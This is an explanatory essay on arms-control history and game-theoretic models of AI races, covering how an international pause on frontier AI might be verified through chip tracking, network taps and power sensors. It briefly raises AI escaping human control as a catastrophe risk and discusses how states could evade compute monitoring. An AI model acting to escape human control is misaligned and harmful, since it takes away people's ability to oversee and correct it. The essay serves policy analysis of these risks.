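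By late September no talks had begun. The Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) reports that Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting could be a starting point but gave no grounds to expect negotiations soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026). Blinova's and Sputnik's accounts both come from Russian state media.

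### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, the disease that Soviet vaccines had just helped to eradicate.

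In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

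Many countries kept the promise, and the convention may have helped make biological weapons disreputable, but it did not stop the country whose compliance mattered most to its rivals.

### When openness is dangerous

If inspections were good enough to bring a quick response to cheating, rivals would not need to trust each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that few countries let inspectors in because inspections can also expose military weaknesses. Someone who searches a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

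Their model sets two conditions for a deal. First, inspections must be good enough to deter cheating. Leaving aside impatience, a country does at least as well to keep its promise if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheat loses if the other side detects the programme or learns of the finished weapons. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying to build them.

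Faster weapons programmes require much closer monitoring. Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the other side needs at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the other side needs at least a 94 per cent chance of detecting it.

The second condition is that inspections must not reveal so much that the other side would do better to attack, or to build weapons aimed at the weaknesses it has found. Suppose that happens once inspections detect cheating more than 60 per cent of the time. A deal over the slower programme is still possible if the detection rate is between 39 and 60 per cent. For the faster programme, any inspections good enough to support a deal would reveal too much.

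Coe and Vaynman compare this theory with the history of several negotiations.

| Negotiation | Could rivals check without inspections? | What could inspections expose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, shipyards took years to build them in plain view | Nothing, as none were needed | Limits |
| Armies and air forces, 1920s and 1930s | No, civilian aircraft and conscripts could quickly serve in war | Britain's shortage of military supplies | No agreement |
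| Long-range missiles, 1969–72 | Yes, satellites could count the silos | Nothing, as none were needed | Limits |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, launchers could move at night | Secrets at almost any missile site | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, under new inspection rules | A ban |
| Iraq's weapons, 1991–2003 | No | How to find and overthrow Saddam Hussein | No lasting deal, then war |

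The talks on intermediate-range missiles show that negotiators can sometimes reduce the risk of inspections exposing secrets. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. It later proposed giving inspectors access to only one missile factory. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Designers of checks on AI development are looking for similar instruments.

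In Iraq, the inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam's life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had stopped its programmes by 1996, and it had little left to hide from the inspectors except information that could help remove Saddam. But American leaders took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

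### Does the theory fit the other cases?

The theory explains part of the Soviet response to Baruch's plan. Inspectors would have found the mines and laboratories that an attacker would want to bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe American generals and commentators who favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. But the United States rejected Gromyko's plan mainly because it would have had to disarm first, and Stalin might have refused even perfectly safe inspections.

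The NPT fits better because its inspectors mostly visit civilian reactors and fuel plants, where countries keep few military secrets. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which inspectors closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants but not military bases. Later attacks on inspected Iranian sites may make openness seem more dangerous. The locations of the main sites were already well known, so the attacks don't show that inspectors supplied the targets, but other governments may still conclude that letting inspectors in did not protect Iran.

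The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to explain. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, and satellites were little help in telling them apart. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that governments want to limit military uses of a technology without giving up valuable civilian ones. The theory therefore predicts no agreement. Governments agreed anyway, perhaps because they expected to lose little if others cheated. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union then cheated, as the theory predicts a poorly monitored country will be tempted to do.

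Later efforts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention faced the same trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. In the 1990s Russia would not open its military biological laboratories to American and British visitors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against biological attack.

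New START's inspections were relatively safe, because each side already knew where the other's silos were and covers hid the design of the warheads from inspectors. The war in Ukraine changed this for Russia. When Putin suspended the treaty in 2023, he complained that Western governments wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. But the risk from inspections doesn't explain why the treaty's limits lapsed in 2026, since Russia had offered to keep them without any inspections.

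Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, thinks the real obstacle is that Russia and China want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union had similar ambitions and still signed several arms treaties. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that each side may also hold out for better terms, even when both would gain from a deal. The American demand to include China fits this explanation.

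Vaynman's book suggests that political change in one country might get its rival to negotiate again. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat has little reason to negotiate. If political change lowers that figure to 50 per cent, the government may think a deal worth trying, provided it comes with strict inspections. Vaynman thinks this happened in 1987, when Ronald Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. They still disagreed that September, three months before Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

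## Why companies and states race to build advanced AI

Governments agreed to limit warheads they already had, but the contest over advanced AI is about who will build it first, and private companies do most of the building. Several simple models show why competitors might rush even if they all believe rushing is dangerous.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, there is a 60 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

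A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and the enmity, e, is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, leaving it less than a 30 per cent chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.3 to the follower, a 60 per cent chance of getting 0.5. If the leader took any more care, the follower would do better by overtaking. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead is dangerous.

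The table applies the model's formulas to teams whose capabilities can range from 0 to 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 per cent | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 45 per cent |
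| Five teams, e = 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others. If capabilities range up to 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

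Knowledge raises the danger in these examples because teams that discover they are close have a reason to drop precautions. But in the model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give weaker competitors some chance of winning by luck. Publishing everyone's capabilities still makes close rivals more reckless, but it also lets rivals who are far apart be more careful. The paper finds that openness is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

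The Cold War has examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that openness might have prevented this rush. In 1957, by contrast, the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up the American programme.

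Much of the later work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work humans do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. In a large enough market, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A company that stayed out would presumably face much the same danger from its rivals' AI without any of the profit.

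### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Some writers think no agreement could stop the race, because the prize is too large. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned in 2024 that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) describes this situation as a permanent prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

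But an AI that escaped human control would ruin the winner too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) therefore call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

Either side could be right, depending on how dangerous governments think a race would be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful development and racing. If either races, both bear an expected loss, c, from a possible catastrophe. In this example, coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that races alone has a 75 per cent chance of coming first. The table shows your country's payoffs, and your rival's are the mirror image.

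| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You are careful | 6 | 4 − c |
| You race | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If c is 1, racing gives you 7 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3 against one that races, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, racing against a careful rival gives you 5 instead of 6, so you would rather be careful too, and the game is an assurance game. The switch comes at c = 2. A government that put the cost of a catastrophe at 100 would reach that point once it believed that racing created a 2 per cent risk.

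Governments that fear catastrophe still need some trust in each other. When c is 3, being careful is the better bet for a government only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. When c is 20, a one-in-ten chance is enough. Both governments must also see the danger. If one thinks c is only 1, it will race, and in this model the other should then race as well.

The forum post gives a similar threshold for the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, two rivals can sustain a mutual pause once that chance exceeds 1 ÷ (k + 1). The threshold is 50 per cent if k is 1, 10 per cent if k is 9, and 1 per cent if k is 99. Hunter Ash, another writer the post quotes, thought the risk would have to be "well north of 50%", which in this model implies that disaster is less bad than winning is good. One reader suggested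 that this might be true for a leader who hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing.

When one country has a large lead, it may be better off pausing even if the other races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a racing country's victory carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and a pausing country's carries none. In one example, the loser gets nothing, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries followed the same policy. Under one of the paper's settings for technological uncertainty, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, it is in the laggard's interest to race and in the leader's interest to pause anyway. The laggard would join the pause only if it thought a catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad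 as winning is good. For evenly matched countries, 1.6 times would be enough to sustain a mutual pause.

### Would the winner take everything?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. That country might need a large lead, which is hard to keep. AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A rival that expected to lose might also sabotage or even bomb data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the lead could grow, but so could the risk that nobody would control the resulting system.

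They represent these doubts in a payoff table. Racing against a country that holds back is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if both countries race, each gets 1, and a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Racing is therefore never worse in their table and sometimes better, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. Their case for restraint needs more than these payoffs. They suggest checks and penalties that would make racing less attractive, and allow that extinction may be far worse than losing to a rival, which the table does not reflect.

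### Rivals who can watch and respond

Companies might restrain one another without a government's help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances steadily. When the leading company gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

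Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both companies raced and by 10 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. If the risk of disaster is constant beyond the safe limit, both do better to keep pace only when that risk is above 10 per cent a year. This threshold is very high, and it would be higher still if racing made profits grow faster. In the full model, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only keeping pace is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between.

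In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Companies in this model can use what they learn about a rival both to compete and to respond when it speeds up. The earlier finding that ignorance is safest comes from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team chooses its precautions once and so can use this information only to compete. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when disaster risk is high relative to profits, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor one another well, each may keep going, hoping the other will give up first.

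The threat of a response also weakens as AGI gets closer. In a repeated version of the game by Abraham and colleagues, every round carries the same chance that somebody builds AGI, which ends the game. Suppose two countries play the prisoner's dilemma above, with c at 1. In each round before AGI arrives, a country scores 1 if both are careful, 0.5 if both race and 1.5 if it races alone. A threat to race forever after a breach then keeps both countries careful only if the chance of AGI in each round is below one half. Above that, too few rounds are likely to remain for the punishment to deter a breach.

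### AI, climate change and nuclear weapons

The earlier global problems differ from AI in ways that affect the chance of an agreement.

| | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive parties | Dozens of countries | Two superpowers at first, nine armed states now | The United States, China and a handful of companies |
| Visibility of harm | Gradual and measurable | Obvious since 1945 | Mostly forecast, with many warning signs hidden inside companies |
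| Time to learn | Decades | Decades | Perhaps only years |
| Private profit | Large, from fossil fuels | Small, because only governments buy the weapons | Potentially enormous |
| Ease of copying | Clean technology spreads easily, which helps | Hard, because bomb fuel is difficult to make | Easy with a stolen or published model, hard from scratch |

The main advantage an AI agreement has over a climate treaty is that it needs far fewer members. An agreement between two governments could cover most frontier AI development.

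*Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that most shared problems become easier to solve as the damage becomes visible and countries deal with one another repeatedly. With AI, there might not be time for either. The argument is too optimistic about climate change, since decades of visible warming have not ended free-riding, and cheap solar panels have probably helped more than fear. But the concern about AI still applies, because governments may have to act before they see the harm they are trying to prevent.

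Nuclear rivals could build bombs without using them, and each could retaliate if the other attacked. But Ash argues that if safety advocates are right, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A country that stayed out of the race might then have no way to retaliate against the winner.

AI models are easy to copy, so a rival can steal one. This makes a lead less valuable, but it also means that a careless company can end up with a careful company's work.

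### Executives and investors

According to Chatham House, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, except in China's state-directed laboratories. Their executives say they take the danger seriously. The forum post reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero".

They also have strong reasons to continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei have both argued that democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race.

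In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. We would expect this from people in an assurance game, who want to slow down only if others do. But they give up little by supporting a joint slowdown before it begins. Critics of government intervention warn that it could protect the leading companies from competitors.

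Investors have put a great deal of money into developing AI quickly. Chatham House cites an estimate that puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. By comparison, the European Union allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. A company that has borrowed or raised money to build data centres needs revenue from them, so a long pause would be expensive even if its executives wanted one.

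### Heads of government

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government said it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. It also argues that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

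In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones. This gap makes an agreement harder, because American leaders could lose their advantage by pausing and Chinese leaders are close enough to hope to catch up. Elections add to the pressure, because an American president who accepts a slowdown would face its drawbacks within a four-year term, while much of the benefit might come later.

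Leaders' beliefs about the risk can change faster than these interests. According to the forum post, Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the danger of losing control of AI. By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

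## What an AI agreement would have to detect and deter

Two governments that feared an AI race could agree to pause it, but each would want to know that the other had stopped. Weapons treaties have worked best when rivals could count large objects, as they counted missiles under START. The closest equivalent for AI is the stock of chips that companies use to train it.

### Counting the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few factories can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored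 data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

Chips already in use are harder to find. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a joint American and Chinese pause called Plan A, is more hopeful. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million missing. Both estimates depend on honest sales records, but CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies.

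Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. The table measures sites in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The table uses this estimate to show what each site could do, assuming that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

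| Size of site | Power | What an observer would see | Time to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 12 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 4 months |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3 years |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A government trying to hide a site could make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

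Once inspectors know where a chip is, they need to know if it moves. Cameras and regular counts would show this. A chip could also report its own location by answering signals from several servers. A signal in a cable travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes four thousandths, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions demonstrations of this method on H100s. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a cheat who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

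### Checking what the chips are doing

A pause would probably let companies keep running their existing models for customers, which is called inference. Inspectors would then have to distinguish inference from training, even though the same chips can do both.

One method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Inference mostly sends text, which takes up little space, while chips training a large model together must constantly exchange updates to it. If a group of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update to a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 28 hours. Scher and Thiergart consider this method promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code.

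Another method is to rerun a sample of the work. A data centre's operator declares which jobs its chips have run, devices called network taps record the data passing between the chips, and inspectors repeat a few of the declared jobs on a computer both sides trust. As with missile inspections, a small sample can be enough. If 300 declarations are false and inspectors rerun 1 per cent of all jobs at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for such a tap, but so far only in outline.

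Sensors could also measure the electricity that chips use. Programs have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from such measurements and other data when the operators cooperated. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that nobody has systematically tested these programs against operators who disguise their work. Researchers are starting to collect the data needed for such tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a newer Nvidia chip, the H200, and the accompanying data include examples of training hidden inside work declared as inference.

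*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six largely independent approaches: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Anyone cheating would have to evade all six. The approaches that rely on people are nearly ready, though their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. The devices could probably be fooled until researchers have done much more work on them.

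| Method | What it could show | How ready it was by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Usable now, if governments admit inspectors |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and secret research | Usable now, but of uncertain reliability |
| Power measurements | Whether a site is running many chips | Usable now for rough estimates |
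| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Demonstrated, but not secure against a state |
| Network taps and rerunning work | Whether chips did what their owner declared | In pilot projects |
| Tamper-proof meters inside chips | How much computing each chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to spread |

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. The engineering firm Amodo Design reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that uses taps and reruns work on H200s, and that the startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team try to defeat such methods on H100s. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries could verify rules for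 data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace the best devices, so a government that wanted an agreement next year might be able to offer more intrusive inspections instead of waiting for them.

Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first equipment would cost in the single-digit billions and that each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1 per cent more.

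### What counting chips would miss

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. A compute limit that covers every dangerous project one year may therefore miss some a few years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would then have to look for smaller sites, which are much harder to find when hidden. AI's capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons inspection rules from 1997 still largely work (Uppsala University, 2026).

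An agreement could restrict the research itself, but work on algorithms is hard to detect because it doesn't require conspicuous infrastructure such as cooling towers. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to enforce such restrictions. Publishing all research might reveal forbidden work sooner, but it would also help anyone violating the agreement. The forum post *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which openness lets companies and non-profits around the world quickly notice a breakthrough that would be "a huge gift" to any secret project.

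Developers can also divide training among many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. A reasoning model can also become more capable without a new training run if it is given more compute when answering.

Copied models are even harder to control. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that if monitors find a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model, they provide information too late for it to serve as a warning. Inspectors therefore need to watch training while it happens.

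### How much detection is enough?

No monitoring system will detect every violation, so governments have to decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

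Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to calculate an answer for AI. The model has two countries that have agreed to pause development, a leader and a follower six months behind. Either might attempt a secret advance by covertly breaking the pause. The other then has a limited time, called its response window, to respond before it loses its position.

The table shows the payoffs to your government. The other government's are the same with the roles reversed.

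| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| You advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each government and that control over the most powerful AI is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, they expect to share control equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

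- If both pause, each expects 90 per cent of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5.
- A country whose secret advance succeeds expects 80 per cent of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.
- If both race, each expects 60 per cent of 3, minus 0.8, which is 1.0.
- A country that waits while its rival advances expects 80 per cent of 1, minus 0.2, which is 0.6.

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time can restart its own programme, which leaves both countries in a race worth 1.0 each. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if it is caught (1.0 instead of 2.5).

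Suppose monitors would discover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and the response window is w months. The chance that they discover nothing in that time is e^(−m × w). Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−m × w) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which means m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383

Gan uses 0.383 as a measure of temptation. With a 12-month window, monitors need a detection rate of at least 0.383 ÷ 12, or about 0.032 a month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, and would have only a 32 per cent chance of discovering it within the window. This is still enough to deter cheating, because a cheat would lose about twice as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. Its expected payoff from cheating is 68 per cent of 3.2 plus 32 per cent of 1.0, or 2.5, the same as for keeping its promise. Four independent methods that each had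 a 10 per cent chance of noticing the programme would together have a 34 per cent chance.

On this calculation, a government with these payoffs has no reason to try, but 68 per cent of attempts would succeed if governments made them. Deterrence offers little protection against a government that values control more highly or underestimates its chance of being caught.

### Would the other country respond?

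The threat to restart deters a rival only if it is believable. In Gan's main example it is, because a country that has caught its rival gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting.

Deterrence works only if the race is not too dangerous. The AI Futures Project scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model implies an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, twice the figure in the main example. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than race, even after catching the follower racing, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the leader's threat to race becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4, but the countries would have no deterrent for about the first six months.

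A much lower risk causes the opposite problem. If a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, countries would certainly respond to cheating, but avoiding the race is worth less to them, so they would almost immediately stop paying for enough monitoring.

### Why time runs out

Each country will pay for monitoring only if the agreement still leaves it better off than racing. In the main example, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan assumes that a discovery rate of one a month would cost each country 27. So neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, monitoring deters a secret advance only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

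The follower begins six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This is because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research, which is much slower.

During the pause the leader stays just as far ahead, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. The later a follower starts cheating, the faster it does research and the less time it needs to catch up. That leaves the leader less time to respond, so both countries must pay for more monitoring.

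| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discovery rate needed per month | What cooperation is worth after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Their preference changes at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Better monitoring could still deter the follower after that, but neither country would think it worth paying for.

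### Buying more time

Several changes would make the agreement last longer or end sooner. The table shows the effect of each one separately, starting from the main example with a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
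| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs twice as much, the response window must be at least 13.8 months, but it is only 12 months on the first day. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that the follower could not catch up before the planned restart, and the model no longer applies.

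In the simulations, matched safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. The same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the main example raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.4 months is enough. This assumes that inspectors checking the pause can also check the safety research at little extra cost.

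The most direct remedy may be to limit the chips themselves, because the response window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's related criticism of Plan A, that large amounts of compute held back from AI research would be "dry tinder" if the agreement collapsed, because both countries could quickly redirect it into a race. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends building more compute under an agreement, but recommends that the parties prepare to control it if the deal breaks down. It treats a breakdown as a bigger danger than a secret project.

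Chip tracking could also slow a cheating country's research, an effect the main example leaves out. Gan's follower cheats with its whole research programme, but a country under inspection might have only its hidden chips to use. With a hundredth of the compute, its own research would run at a tenth of the speed. It could still copy the leader, so secrecy matters too. Halving the speed of copying would add 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time. Open research might help to expose cheats, but it would also make copying easier.

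An agreement is harder to sustain between countries that are more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much in the main example, but if monitoring cost half as much, they could afford it and the agreement could at least begin. Restricting a rival's access to chips might therefore make an agreement easier to keep, although it could also make the rival less willing to sign.

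### What the model leaves out

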